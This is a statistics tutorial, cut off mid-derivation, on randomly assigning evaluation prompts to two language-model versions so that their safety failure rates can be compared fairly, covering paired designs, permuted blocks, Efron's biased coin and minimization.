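# Balanced random assignment of evaluation prompts to two model versions: when the comparison of safety rates stays valid

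## Comparing the failure rates of two model versions

Balanced random assignment divides the subjects of an experiment between two alternatives by chance, under a rule that keeps the two groups alike on characteristics known in advance. Medical researchers developed it for clinical trials, where each patient usually receives only one of the treatments, and where a new drug would look bad if it happened to go to the sicker patients. The same problem comes up in safety evaluations of large language models, the AI systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude. A safety evaluation gives the model a set of prompts and counts how often it responds in a way it never should, for example with working instructions for a weapon. Developers replace these models every few months, so the practical question is mostly whether the new version, B, fails more often than the current version, A.

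In most evaluations, both versions can answer every prompt. When they cannot, the evaluator has to send some prompts to A and the rest to B. Chance then affects which version gets the harder prompts, and the statistical analysis has to account for this.

Each *unit* is assigned to one of the two versions. A unit can be a single prompt, a whole conversation, or a user who will go on to have many conversations. A judge, either a person or a second language model working from a written policy, then decides whether the version's response was unsafe. An unsafe response scores 1 and a safe one 0, and the *failure rate* is the share of units that score 1. Many publications instead report a safety rate, the share that score 0. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) reports that human reviewers rated 85% of responses from OpenAI's o3 and 90% of those from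 the later GPT-5 Thinking as safe, which means failure rates of 15% and 10%. If the judge is more lenient toward version B's writing style, no method of assignment will remove that bias.

### Two potential outcomes, one of them visible

Each unit has a verdict it would get if A handled it and a verdict it would get if B did. Statisticians call these the unit's *potential outcomes* and write them $Y_i(A)$ and $Y_i(B)$ for unit $i$, each equal to 0 or 1. A language model's output is normally partly random, so the same version may fail on a prompt in one run and pass in the next. $Y_i(A)$ is therefore the verdict on the single response that A would give in the current run.

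The *average difference* is the failure rate if all units in the population went to B, minus the rate if all went to A:

$$\Delta = E[Y(B)] - E[Y(A)]$$

Here $E$ means the average over the population, and a positive value means that B is worse. Suppose that both versions fail on 4% of prompts and that about half of the failures coincide. The potential outcomes of 1,000 prompts would then fall roughly like this:

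| | B safe | B fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A safe** | 941 | 19 | 960 |
| **A fails** | 19 | 21 | 40 |
| **Total** | 960 | 40 | 1,000 |

An evaluator who runs both versions on every prompt sees all four inner numbers. An evaluator who splits the prompts sees only one potential outcome per prompt, and so can estimate only the totals, which are 40 failures in 1,000 for A from one half of the prompts and 40 in 1,000 for B from the other half. The totals are enough to estimate the average difference, since $\Delta$ is one total rate minus the other. But they don't show that the verdict changes on 38 prompts in 1,000 when B replaces A. The average difference is zero because B fixes 19 failures and introduces 19 new ones, and an evaluator who splits the prompts can't distinguish this from no change.

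### What random assignment secures

If testers choose which version gets each prompt, they may be curious about the new version, B, and try their hardest prompts on it. B would then have the higher failure rate even if the two versions were identical, because the observed rates reflect both the versions' behaviour and the difficulty of the prompts each one received.

Random assignment cuts the link between difficulty and version. In its plainest form, *simple randomization*, an independent coin toss decides the version for every unit and ignores the unit's characteristics. The units that land in group B are then a random sample of all the units, so their failure rate estimates the rate that B would have had on everything, and the same goes for A. Subtracting one observed rate from the other gives an estimate of $\Delta$ that is right on average over all the ways in which the coins could have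 fallen. (This takes for granted that the verdict on a unit depends only on the version which that unit itself received.)

This argument does not use harm category, language, prompt length or anything else that might make a failure more likely. An *outcome model* is a statistical equation that relates failure to such characteristics of the unit, for instance a logistic regression in which each harm category and each language multiplies the odds of failure by a fixed factor. If the equation is wrong, perhaps because B is worse only in Swahili, an estimate that depends on it can be wrong too, and more data will not fix the error. The plain difference in failure rates after simple randomization is *model-free*, meaning that it stays valid whether or not any outcome model is correct.

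Model-free methods still make assumptions, including one about where the prompts come from. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) set out what has become a standard starting point for such comparisons, which is to treat the prompts in an evaluation as random, independent draws from a very large unseen population of prompts. This assumption lets an evaluator use results on these 2,000 prompts to estimate how the versions behave on prompts of the same kind, which is usually what the evaluator wants to know. The assumption fits less well when the prompts are variations on one another, or when a fixed test set was not sampled from a larger population.

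Even when the comparison is right on average, a single run can be off by chance. Suppose 200 of 2,000 prompts are hard, and both versions fail on 22% of the hard prompts and 2% of the others, or 4% overall. If a coin toss assigns each prompt, each version will get about 100 hard prompts, but in roughly 6% of runs one version will get at least 114. With a split of 114 to 86 and 1,000 prompts in each group, the expected failure rates are 4.28% for the version with more hard prompts and 3.72% for the other, a gap of 0.56 percentage points even though the two versions are equally safe.

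A chance imbalance like this is not a bias, and a correctly calculated margin of error already includes it. Still, an evaluator who sees that B received 114 of the 200 hard prompts has some reason to be unhappy with a procedure that splits them evenly only on average. Assignment rules such as permuted blocks and minimization are designed to prevent lopsided splits on characteristics that the evaluator can record beforehand.

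### Why not let both versions answer everything?

For ordinary test prompts, there is usually no good reason not to have both versions answer every prompt, which ensures that neither gets a harder set. Yuan and colleagues drew about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic, had each version answer every prompt four times, and had an automated grader mark every answer safe or unsafe. For 2,000 prompts, they also showed human reviewers the two versions' answers side by side, in random order and without naming the versions.

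How much this is worth can be calculated. The *standard error* of an estimate is the typical size of its chance error, and an interval of 1.96 standard errors to either side will contain the true value in about 95% of evaluations. For a failure rate $p$ measured on $n$ independent prompts, the standard error is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. Miller gives two formulas for the difference between versions. When different prompts went to A and B, the comparison is unpaired, and the squared errors simply add up:

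$$SE_{\text{unpaired}} = \sqrt{SE_A^2 + SE_B^2}$$

When the same prompts went to both, the comparison is paired, and the correlation $r$ between the two versions' scores comes off:

$$SE_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{SE_A^2 + SE_B^2 - 2\,r\,SE_A\,SE_B}$$

The table of 1,000 prompts above shows why. The 21 prompts on which both versions fail and the 941 on which both are safe add nothing to the difference, so only the 38 mixed prompts produce noise. In a split, every hard prompt counts against whichever version happens to receive it.

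With a failure rate of 4% in both versions, $p(1-p)$ is 0.0384. Splitting 2,000 prompts into two groups of 1,000 gives a standard error of $\sqrt{0.0384/1000 + 0.0384/1000}$, or 0.88 percentage points, for the difference in failure rates. If both versions answer the same prompts and their results have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error is 0.62 points with 1,000 prompts and 0.44 points with 2,000. The last column below uses Miller's formula to give the smallest true difference that an evaluation would detect 80% of the time at the usual 5% significance level. These values are slightly too low, because a higher failure rate in B would also increase the variance.

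| Design | Prompts | Responses | Standard error (points) | 95% margin (points) | Detectable difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split, 1,000 to each version | 2,000 | 2,000 | 0.88 | ±1.72 | 2.5 |
| Both versions answer | 1,000 | 2,000 | 0.62 | ±1.21 | 1.7 |
| Both versions answer | 2,000 | 4,000 | 0.44 | ±0.86 | 1.2 |

The standard error falls from 0.88 in the first row to 0.44 in the last for two reasons. Having both versions answer all 2,000 prompts doubles the number of responses, which would reduce the standard error to 0.62 even with no correlation. The rest of the reduction occurs because hard prompts raise both versions' failure rates, and this shared effect cancels in the difference. An evaluator who split the prompts between the versions would need 8,000 prompts to reach 0.44.

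(Readers who check these figures against Miller's article will find a discrepancy. Miller's own illustration also has a correlation of 0.5 and puts the saving in variance, the square of the standard error, at one third, from 1/6 to 1/9. The formula gives 1/12, a saving of one half. The slip carries over into the article's example of a sample-size calculation, where the required 969 questions should be about 727.)

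A correlation of 0.5 is an assumption, and the gain depends on it. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) compared six small open language models from three developers on 1,497 multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge. The paired standard error was 1.28 points, compared with about 1.57 for an unpaired analysis of the same answers. That implies a correlation of roughly one third, which would change the middle row of the table from 0.62 to 0.72. Successive versions of one product might share more of their failures than these models did, or fewer if the developer trained B specifically on the prompts that A got wrong.

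The 2026 literature mostly extends Miller's framework without changing the formulas for two versions. Mandujano Reyes shows that the paired comparison is a special case of a standard analysis for any number of versions. In simulations with four equally good versions, testing all six pairs without correcting for the number of tests produced at least one false alarm 19% of the time. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) provides a software library that runs established tests on a table of scores, including McNemar's test, which compares the counts of the two kinds of mixed prompt (19 and 19 in the example above). The library also has unpaired tests for scores that cannot be matched prompt by prompt. Chandrahas had to use one to compare nine language models for which only overall accuracies were public. Both works start from existing scores, so neither addresses how to divide the prompts.

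### Units that can meet only one version

People are the clearest case. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had British adults talk with an AI system every weekday for four weeks to see whether a system that behaves like a friend makes people attached to it. They could not have given each participant the friendly variant for one month and the reserved one for the next and treated the months as a matched pair, because the first month changes the person. Participants rated the friendlier variants 11 points out of 100 more engaging than the reserved ones in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. The same problem applies to persuasion studies such as *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026), which measured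 whether a short conversation with a chatbot changed people's views on immigration and the minimum wage. A participant persuaded by version A would start the conversation with version B already holding different views.

Long conversations with human testers are also hard to compare, even when the tester is a hired professional whose own state of mind is of no interest. The tester's second message responds to the version's first answer, so after two or three turns the conversations with A and B are about different things. An evaluator can still have the same tester attempt the same goal against both versions, but that doubles the tester's hours and introduces an order effect, because the tester starts the second conversation having learned from the first what works.

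With simulated users, a program can start the same conversation with every version. Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2025), in *DIAL*, tried this for a mental-health support chatbot, partly because live testing is slow and costly and may expose users to a worse system. They trained a language model to imitate the chatbot's real users, then checked whether 14 chatbot configurations had similar rates of problematic messages with simulated and real users. The correlation was 0.82 for the best simulator and 0.48 for GPT-4o when it was only instructed to play a user. Off-the-shelf models generally produced simulated users who were unrealistically compliant and exposed too few problems. A correlation of 0.82 is high enough to screen out bad candidates, but it does not establish that the simulated difference between two similar versions has the right size, or even the right sign.

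Some prompts can also be used only once. An organisation with a secret test set may decide that a prompt is no longer secret after it has been sent to an outside company's server, and so may allow each prompt to be sent only once. Tasks from real work can also be impossible to repeat. For example, after a coding agent has changed a developer's files, the original task no longer exists.

Expensive agent runs do not by themselves justify splitting the tasks between the versions. If one run costs hundreds of dollars and the budget covers 2,000 runs, the evaluator can split 2,000 tasks between the versions or give 1,000 tasks to both. The first two rows of the table compare these options, and pairing gives the more precise comparison whenever the correlation is positive. Splitting makes sense here if the evaluator also wants to see as many different tasks as possible, for example to discover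 unforeseen kinds of failure, and will accept a less precise comparison.

Finally, an operator may want evidence from live traffic because test prompts are a poor guide to it. Chen, Malhotra and colleagues (2025), in *How can we assess human-agent interactions?*, found that GPT-5 beat Claude Sonnet 4 on six of seven coding benchmarks, but users preferred Claude Sonnet 4 for four of the seven corresponding kinds of work. A paired comparison on the benchmarks would have measured the difference in benchmark performance very precisely, but not which model users preferred.

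### Random assignment to versions in practice

Most published examples measure something other than safety failures, but the assignment works in the same way. *Repurposing the scientific literature with vision-language models* (Alyakin, Stryker et al., 2025) gives the simplest example, a blinded hospital trial in late 2024 in which neurosurgery staff asked a chatbot for possible diagnoses after seeing a patient. For each new conversation, the software independently picked at random between GPT-4o and CNS-Obsidian, a much smaller system that the team had trained on neurosurgery journals. This method, called simple randomization, sent 38 conversations to GPT-4o and 32 to CNS-Obsidian. If you toss a fair coin 70 times, the chance of a split at least that uneven is more than half.

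Clinicians rated the first answer helpful in 58% of the GPT-4o conversations and 41% of the CNS-Obsidian conversations. The unpaired formula gives this 17-point difference a standard error of about 12 points, so the data are compatible with anything from CNS-Obsidian being 40 points worse to it being 6 points better. The team concluded that its system was not inferior, but 70 conversations are too few to support that conclusion. The team also didn't need to split the conversations between the systems to check whether a list of diagnoses contained the right one. That doesn't depend on how the clinician reacts to the list, so both systems could have answered all 70 opening messages. For one patient, Alyakin and colleagues did print both potential outcomes, the answer GPT-4o gave and the one CNS-Obsidian would have given.

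Chen, Malhotra and colleagues compared coding agents on OpenHands, an open-source agent with a public web platform. They randomly assigned each new conversation to one of two versions, at first Claude 3.7 Sonnet or Claude Sonnet 4, and in a later test Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-5. A developer who returned to an old conversation kept its version, but one who started a new conversation could be assigned the other version. The same developer could therefore appear in both groups, so the conversations were not strictly independent. Only about 5% of interactions received a rating, so the team trained a program to predict the missing ratings and combined the predictions with the real ratings in a way that corrects for the program's errors. This narrowed the 95% interval for the first comparison from between −4.0% and 11.8% to between 2.0% and 8.1%. The correction works however bad the predictions are,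 but it requires that rated and unrated conversations come from the same population, and the rated ones contained noticeably more messages from the user.

Operators of commercial systems often test a new system on a small share of users first. *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (2026) describes such a test of a customer-service assistant, with 5% of traffic in the experiment. Users were randomly assigned, 1,328 to the old design and 1,346 to the new one. The share of responses that transferred the user to a human agent at the user's request fell from 5.60% to 3.08%, with a 95% interval for the change from −4.1 to −0.9 points. The test compared whole system designs rather than language models alone, but the rates and the width of the interval are close to those in the first row of the table above.

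A difference can be attributed to the model version only if everything else stays the same. *Selling in the Wild* (2026) randomly assigned visitors on 100 shopping and booking sites to different sales agents between May and September 2026. All the agents had the same chat window, tools, instruction template and output filter. The experimenters also ran an A/A test, which compares two groups that receive identical treatment, so any difference beyond chance points to a fault in the assignment or record-keeping. The test passed on 98 of the 100 sites, and a few sites in 100 would fail by chance even without a fault.

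Group sizes can indicate how participants were assigned. In the first of their two experiments, Chen, Kalla and Le randomly assigned about 8,000 people to Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 or Grok 4, which produced groups of 2,018, 2,055, 1,942 and 2,001. Independent random draws typically produce a spread of this size. The team later checked twelve characteristics, including age, sex, party and prior opinions, and found that the groups differed no more than chance would explain. Kirk and colleagues assigned their 1,996 treated participants to five variants of one system, from very reserved to very friendly, and every group had between 394 and 402 members. Independent draws would produce groups this even in fewer than one experiment in 300, so the assignment method was probably designed to keep the sizes close. Groups of equal size can still differ in composition, such as in how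 many lonely people or hard prompts each contains.

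## Assigning prompts by permuted blocks, biased coins and minimization

To make the two groups alike in composition, the evaluator first picks a few *factors*, characteristics likely to predict failure, such as harm category or language, and gives each factor a short list of *levels*. English and Hindi would be two levels of the factor language. Prompt length would have to be cut into bands first. Every unit then belongs to one *cell*, a combination of one level from each factor, such as self-harm, Hindi, multi-turn. (The trial literature calls a cell a stratum.)

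Permuted blocks and biased coins balance the two versions within each cell. Minimization aims at *marginal balance*, which means equal shares of each version within each level of each factor, considered separately. Statisticians developed all three rules for patients who arrive one by one and need treatment immediately, so they assign one unit at a time. The forms given here are for an equal split between A and B.

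### Permuted blocks

Marvin Zelen proposed stratified permuted blocks in 1974. The inputs are the factors, their levels and an even block size, say 4. A block of 4 holds two A's and two B's in one of six possible orders: AABB, ABAB, ABBA, BAAB, BABA or BBAA. For each new prompt, the program goes through these steps:

1. Find the prompt's cell.
2. If the cell has no block in progress, draw one of the six orders at random.
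3. Give the prompt the next version in the cell's block, and cross that entry off.

The method outputs a version for the prompt and an updated block for its cell. The cell is exactly balanced each time a block fills, and within a block one version can lead by at most 2 prompts. Shao (2021) notes in *Inference after covariate-adaptive randomisation* that the last block in a cell may stay incomplete.

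### The biased coin

Bradley Efron designed his 1971 biased coin to keep the two groups of a whole trial equal in size without using blocks. Shao and others applied it separately within each cell in 2010. The inputs are the factors, their levels and a probability $p$ between 1/2 and 1.

1. Find the prompt's cell, and count how many earlier prompts in it went to A and to B.
2. If the counts are equal, toss a fair coin.
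3. If they differ, choose the version with fewer prompts with probability $p$, and the other version with probability $1-p$.

The rule again outputs a version for the prompt and new counts for the cell. Efron studied the rule's long-run behaviour, and *Exact properties of Efron's biased coin randomization procedure* (2010) later supplied exact formulas. Chernoff (2008), in *Forcing a Sequential Experiment to be Balanced*, compared the rule at $p = 2/3$ with blocks and with simple randomization. At this value, after a large even number of prompts, the cell is exactly balanced with probability 1/2, one version leads by 2 with probability 3/8, and the lead is 4 or more with probability 1/8. The lead has no hard limit, unlike in a block, but the rule also never makes an assignment certain in advance, as a block does with its last entry.

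### Too many cells

The number of cells grows quickly with each added factor. Twelve harm categories, five languages and two conversation types (single-turn and multi-turn) make 12 × 5 × 2 = 120 cells. With 2,000 prompts, a cell would hold about 17 on average, and roughly three in four cells would end with a partly filled block. Each of those blocks can leave one version ahead by 1 or 2 prompts. Which version is ahead varies randomly from cell to cell, so these imbalances can add up across many cells.

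Unfinished blocks matter more when there are few prompts. If all 120 cells are equally common and the block size is 4, unfinished blocks give the overall difference between the two group sizes a standard deviation of about 10, whether there are 200 prompts or 2,000. Simple randomization would give about 45 with 2,000 prompts, but only about 14 with 200. With 200 prompts, most cells receive no more than two, so blocks balance the groups only slightly better than a coin toss would. The biased coin has the same problem, because the first prompt in every cell gets a fair toss. Stuart Pocock and Richard Simon proposed a new method in *Sequential treatment assignment with balancing for prognostic factors* (1975) because, they argued, blocks within cells are inadequate once the number of cells approaches the sample size.

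*Minimization in randomized clinical trials* (Coart, Bamps and colleagues, 2023) shows by simulation how large imbalances can get. Each simulated trial drew 500 patients from old ovarian cancer trials. The factors to balance were hospital (20 of them) and five medical characteristics, which together make more than 3,000 possible cells. Averaged over the simulated trials, the largest difference between the two groups at any factor level was 23 patients under simple randomization, 20 under blocks of 4, and 4 under minimization.

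An evaluator who has the whole list of prompts in advance can do better than blocks of 4 by splitting each cell in half at random, as if the cell were one long block. Only cells with an odd number of prompts then have one left over. This helps with a fixed test set of 2,000 prompts. It helps much less with a list of 200, where many cells hold a single prompt, and it is impossible with live users.

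### Minimization

Donald Taves published minimization in 1974, and Pocock and Simon arrived at it independently a year later. The program keeps a running table with one row per factor level, 12 + 5 + 2 = 19 rows in total, instead of tracking 120 cells. The inputs are the factors and their levels, a weight $w_j$ for each factor $j$ (usually 1), and the probability $p$ of following the score.

1. Look up the rows for the new prompt's levels, and read off how many earlier prompts in each row went to A ($N_{jA}$) and to B ($N_{jB}$).
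2. Work out the total imbalance in these rows if the prompt went to A, and again if it went to B:

$$S_A = \sum_j w_j\,\lvert N_{jA} + 1 - N_{jB} \rvert, \qquad S_B = \sum_j w_j\,\lvert N_{jA} - N_{jB} - 1 \rvert$$

3. Choose the version with the smaller score with probability $p$, and the other with probability $1-p$. If the scores are equal, toss a fair coin.
4. Add the prompt to the rows of the version it received.

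The output is a version for the prompt and an updated table. Many programs square the differences instead of taking absolute values.

Suppose the next prompt is about self-harm, is not in English and opens a multi-turn conversation. (To keep the example short, language has only two levels here, English and other.)

| Row for the next prompt | A so far | B so far | Difference if A gets it | Difference if B gets it |
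|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 12 | 10 | 3 | 1 |
| Not in English | 20 | 23 | 2 | 4 |
| Multi-turn | 31 | 30 | 2 | 0 |
| **Sum** | 63 | 63 | **7** | **5** |
| **Sum of squares** | | | **17** | **17** |

With absolute differences, B has the smaller score, 5 against 7. If $p$ is 0.8, the program draws a random number between 0 and 1 and assigns B when it is below 0.8. If it assigns B, the rows become 12 to 11, 20 to 24 and 31 to 31. This increases the language imbalance, so the next non-English prompts are more likely to go to A.

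With squared differences, both scores are 17 and a fair coin decides. The absolute score gives the prompt to B because, with two versions, it depends only on which version is ahead in each row, and A is ahead in two rows and B in one. The squared score also depends on the size of each lead, and A's leads of 2 and 1 exactly offset B's lead of 3. Coart and colleagues explain that, with squared differences and equal weights, the favoured version is simply the one whose counts so far have the smaller total. Here both totals are 63, so the versions tie. In their own worked example the two scores favour opposite treatments, but they report that simulations have found little difference between the scores over a whole trial, with perhaps a slight advantage for squares.

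The evaluator can use weights to prioritize one factor over the others. In the example, doubling the weight of language ties the absolute scores at 9. The squared scores become 21 for A and 33 for B, which makes A the favourite. In practice, weights may be unnecessary. Coart and colleagues reviewed 50 trials that their institute had randomized by minimization, and none used weights. Thirteen added the overall number of patients in each group as an extra row to keep the group sizes close.

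The probability $p$ sets how strictly the program follows the score. At 1/2 the method is simple randomization, and at 1 it is Taves's original version, in which only ties are broken at random. Coart and colleagues recommend 0.8 to 0.9, and a survey of British trialists, *Use of randomisation in clinical trials*, found values from 0.66 to 0.95. With a single factor, minimization is the same as the biased coin within cells.

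### How close the balance gets

Tao and Zhang (2026), in *An Improved Minimization Method*, measured marginal balance in 5,000 simulated experiments at each of four sizes. They used two factors with two levels each and a $p$ of 0.9. Their measure is the number of units at a level assigned to one group minus half of all units at that level, which is half the difference between the two groups' counts. The table gives its standard deviation for a level that covers half of the units and for one that covers 70%.

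| Units | Simple randomization, 50% level | Minimization, 50% level | Simple randomization, 70% level | Minimization, 70% level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.55 | 0.50 | 4.17 | 0.49 |
| 200 | 4.91 | 0.49 | 5.86 | 0.49 |
| 400 | 7.13 | 0.51 | 8.44 | 0.50 |
| 800 | 9.86 | 0.50 | 11.74 | 0.50 |

Under simple randomization, the imbalance grows with the square root of the number of units but shrinks as a share of the group, so large experiments can do without balancing. Under minimization, it stays at about half a unit however long the experiment runs, because the program keeps correcting it.

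Real trials come close to this. In the 50 trials that Coart and colleagues reviewed, which had between 28 and 3,509 patients, the difference at any factor level never exceeded 7 patients. In the 42 trials that recorded age but did not balance on it, the difference for age reached 21.

In the earlier example of 2,000 prompts, an unlucky 114 to 86 split of the 200 hard ones created a gap of 0.56 percentage points. Minimization with difficulty as a factor would usually split the hard prompts 100 to 100 or 101 to 99, and a 101 to 99 split creates a gap of 0.04 points. The standard error of the comparison falls much less, from 0.88 to about 0.83 points, because most of the noise comes from which individual prompts happen to fail. An evaluator who needs a much more precise comparison therefore still needs more prompts. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the guide to the standard checklist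 for reporting trials, says that simple randomization usually suffices with several hundred participants or more, but that restricted randomization can also benefit larger trials, for instance if they might stop early. Balancing is more worthwhile when the evaluation is small or includes a harm category with only 30 prompts.

Marginal balance leaves the split inside a single cell largely to chance. Minimization causes other problems when the groups are unequal, such as 80% of prompts to A and 20% to B.

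### Use in clinical trials

Medical trials usually balance their groups on chosen factors. *Ideal vs. real* (Ciolino, Palac and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 298 trials published in four leading medical journals in the first halves of 2009 and 2014. Of these, 237 balanced on factors, 205 by stratification, mostly with blocks, and 32 by minimization or another method that adapts to the running totals. Four of the 298 reported purely random assignment. *A systematic review of randomisation method use in RCTs* (Bruce, Juszczak and colleagues, 2022) covered 330 trials published in 2019 and found 162 with stratified blocks, 49 with minimization and 20 with simple randomization. Minimization was more common in trials with many factors and many cells. One team started with stratified blocks, noticed that its groups were becoming unbalanced, and switched to minimization during recruitment.

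Ciolino and colleagues suspect that the programming deters trial teams from using minimization. *Investigating the relationship between predictability and imbalance in minimisation* (McPherson, Campbell and Elbourne, 2013) describes a trial called COMET in which a programming error in the randomization left the groups badly unbalanced on age and ethnicity, and the team's advisers recommended recruiting the entire sample again. But a developer who already runs evaluations by script can implement minimization in a few dozen lines of code, and a dry run on dummy prompts would expose such an error in minutes.

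### Guessing the next version

A rule that corrects imbalances also makes the next assignment partly predictable. If the first two entries in a block of 4 were both A, the next two must be B. This is a concern in clinical trials when a doctor chooses which patient to enrol next. *The impact of selection bias in randomized multi-arm parallel group clinical trials* builds on a model by Blackwell and Hodges, in which an investigator who favours one treatment, consciously or not, guesses which treatment is due next and picks a patient accordingly.

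A human tester who makes up attacks on the spot is in the same position as the doctor. Suppose the tester can tell the versions apart by their style, keeps a tally, and guesses the next version correctly 70% of the time. If the tester tries a hard prompt whenever B seems due and an easy one whenever A does, 70% of B's prompts and 30% of A's will be hard. At the failure rates in the earlier example (22% on hard prompts and 2% on easy ones), B would fail on 16% of its prompts and A on 8%, even though the two versions are equally safe. Balancing on harm category would not prevent this, because every category has hard and easy prompts. Under simple randomization, the guesses would be right half the time and the gap would disappear.

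A success rate of 70% is realistic for someone who knows the rule and everything that has happened so far. Coart and colleagues simulated the best possible guesser for blocks of 4 and for minimization with $p = 0.9$:

| Factors | Blocks, group totals known | Minimization, group totals known | Blocks, full history known | Minimization, full history known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 63% | 71% | 72% |
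| 3 | 54% | 65% | 70% | 83% |
| 5 | 52% | 65% | 67% | 86% |

Extra factors make block assignments harder to guess, because more cells are nearly empty and each new block starts with an even chance. But they make minimization assignments easier to guess, because ties become rarer. McPherson and colleagues found that when $p = 1$, ties made up half of all assignments with one two-level factor, but only 15% with four.

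The obvious remedy is to lower $p$. With four factors, an informed guesser could have derived 85% of assignments from the rule when $p$ was 1, and 65% when it was 0.7. Lowering $p$ also loosens the balance, which McPherson and colleagues considered acceptable from about 300 units upward but not at 100. With a single factor, lowering $p$ achieved almost nothing. Each departure from the score creates an imbalance that the program then has to correct, so ties become less frequent, which cancels the gain.

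With human testers, it is more effective to withhold the information. The evaluator can hide the version names, the running totals or the list of factors from the testers, or have them write their attacks in advance and use them in a fixed order. If none of this is practical, simple randomization is the safer choice, because no other method is less predictable, according to *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to writing trial protocols.

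An automated pipeline largely avoids the problem. The prompts exist before the run starts and a program takes them in an order fixed in advance, so nobody can use a predictable assignment to choose the next prompt. The exception is an automated attacker that writes each new prompt after reading earlier replies. Assignment should still include some randomness, because the statistical comparison relies on it. McPherson and colleagues cite ICH E9, the international guideline on trial statistics, which advises against fully deterministic rules.

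Someone can still interfere with an automated run by rerunning the assignment with new random seeds until the split seems to favour version B, or by removing prompts after seeing which version they were assigned to. Saving the prompt list, its order and the seed before the run makes such changes detectable. Coart and colleagues advise trial statisticians to reproduce the actual assignments from the original seed before analysing the results, and an evaluator can do the same.

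### Factors must be fixed before the response

The program must have a unit's factors before it assigns a version, and nothing the version does afterwards may change them. The mathematical framework in *Inference on Average Treatment Effect under Minimization and Other Covariate-Adaptive Randomization Methods* (Ye, Yi and Shao, 2020) likewise places each patient's factors before that patient's assignment. Trial software can enforce this order. In the 2026 trial *Impact of a pharmacist-led implant education service on patient knowledge*, the system revealed a patient's group only after the pharmacist had entered and validated all the minimization factors, and nobody could change the group by hand.

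This is easy to get wrong in AI evaluations. A prompt's language can be read from the prompt itself. Conversation type can be used as a factor if the test script specifies a multi-turn conversation from the start, but with live users, whether a conversation goes beyond one turn depends partly on the first answer. Suppose A and B each receive 100 hard and 900 easy prompts and fail at the same rates as before, so that both fail on 4% overall. With A, only the hard prompts lead to multi-turn conversations. B often ends with a follow-up question, so 300 of its easy prompts do too. If the evaluator sorts the conversations by their actual length, the failure rate in multi-turn conversations is 22% for A and 7% for B, while both have 2% in single-turn ones. B looks 15 points safer in multi-turn conversations, and almost 4 points safer in an average weighted by conversation type, although the two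 versions are equally safe.

Harm category carries a similar risk if the judge assigns it while reading the response. The judge might label a request about medication doses as self-harm if the version answers with a crisis hotline, and as medical advice if it answers with a table of doses. The label should come only from the prompt or from what the evaluator knew about the user before the first message.

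When a label turns out to be wrong, Coart and colleagues recommend leaving the recorded value unchanged for assignment, because correcting it changes the running totals and therefore the later assignments. If somebody relabels A's hard prompts as easy, A appears to be short of hard prompts, and the program will steer the next ones to A. The evaluator should keep both labels, using the original for any comparison that adjusts for the balancing factors and the corrected one for reporting results by category. If a label may be missing at assignment, "unknown" can be its own level.

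## What minimization leaves unbalanced, and when the ordinary test fails

Minimization evens out every row of its table, but while the table has a row for self-harm and a row for Hindi, it has none for Hindi self-harm prompts. Suppose an evaluation has 2,000 prompts from two harm categories and two languages, with 500 in each of the four cells, and the assignment comes out like this:

| Cell | To A | To B | B's lead |
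|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm, Hindi | 244 | 256 | +12 |
| Self-harm, English | 256 | 244 | −12 |
| Other, Hindi | 256 | 244 | −12 |
| Other, English | 244 | 256 | +12 |

Each version has 500 self-harm prompts and 500 others, and 500 prompts in each language. Because these totals match, minimization has no imbalance left to correct, even though no combination of topic and language is split evenly between the versions.

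To measure this, let $T_i$ be 1 if unit $i$ goes to B and 0 if it goes to A. The imbalance in cell $s$ is

$$D(s) = \sum_{i \text{ in } s} \left(T_i - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

which is half of B's lead in the cell, so +6 or −6 in the table.

### How cell imbalances grow

Ye, Yi and Shao distinguish three types of assignment rule by how these imbalances behave as units accumulate. The imbalances stay bounded under permuted blocks or a biased coin within cells. Under simple randomization, the typical imbalance in a cell grows like the square root of the cell's size, to about 22 in a cell of 500, and imbalances in different cells are independent.

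Minimization fits neither description, because it makes the cells depend on each other. Once B leads by 12 in Hindi self-harm, balanced totals for each language and topic determine the other three leads in the table. *Consistent Covariance estimation for stratum imbalances under minimization method for covariate-adaptive randomization* (Zhao, Song and colleagues, 2022) shows that with two factors of two levels each, the cell imbalances always settle into this plus-and-minus pattern and grow with the square root of the number of units. *Inference under Covariate-Adaptive Randomization* (Bugni, Canay and Shaikh, 2017) excludes minimization from its theory because of this dependence between cells.

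More factors leave more room for uneven cells. In the earlier example with 120 cells, the 19 rows of the table impose only 17 independent constraints, because the rows of each factor add up to the same total. That leaves 103 independent ways for cells to be uneven while every row is even. Zhai and Hu (2026), in *Strong Simultaneous Inference for Restricted Mean Survival Time Processes in Multi-Arm Trials*, proved that common forms of minimization reduce none of these patterns below the square-root scale. If these patterns vary about as much as they would under simple randomization, the typical lead in a cell is still 93% as large.

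Tao and Zhang reassigned the 1,156 patients of an HIV trial 5,000 times, balancing on four factors whose combinations form 64 cells. Minimization reduced the standard deviation of the imbalance among men from 15.20 to 0.68. In the one cell they report, the standard deviation went from 0.71 to 0.70, though that cell held only about two patients.

### What a cell imbalance does to the raw difference

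The raw difference is B's observed failure rate minus A's. If each version gets exactly half of the $n$ units, it equals

$$\hat\Delta = \frac{2}{n}\sum_i \Big[T_i\,Y_i(B) - (1-T_i)\,Y_i(A)\Big]$$

Writing $T_i$ as $\tfrac12 + (T_i - \tfrac12)$ and collecting terms gives

$$\hat\Delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \Big[Y_i(B) - Y_i(A)\Big] + \frac{4}{n}\sum_i \left(T_i - \tfrac12\right)\bar Y_i, \qquad \bar Y_i = \frac{Y_i(A)+Y_i(B)}{2}$$

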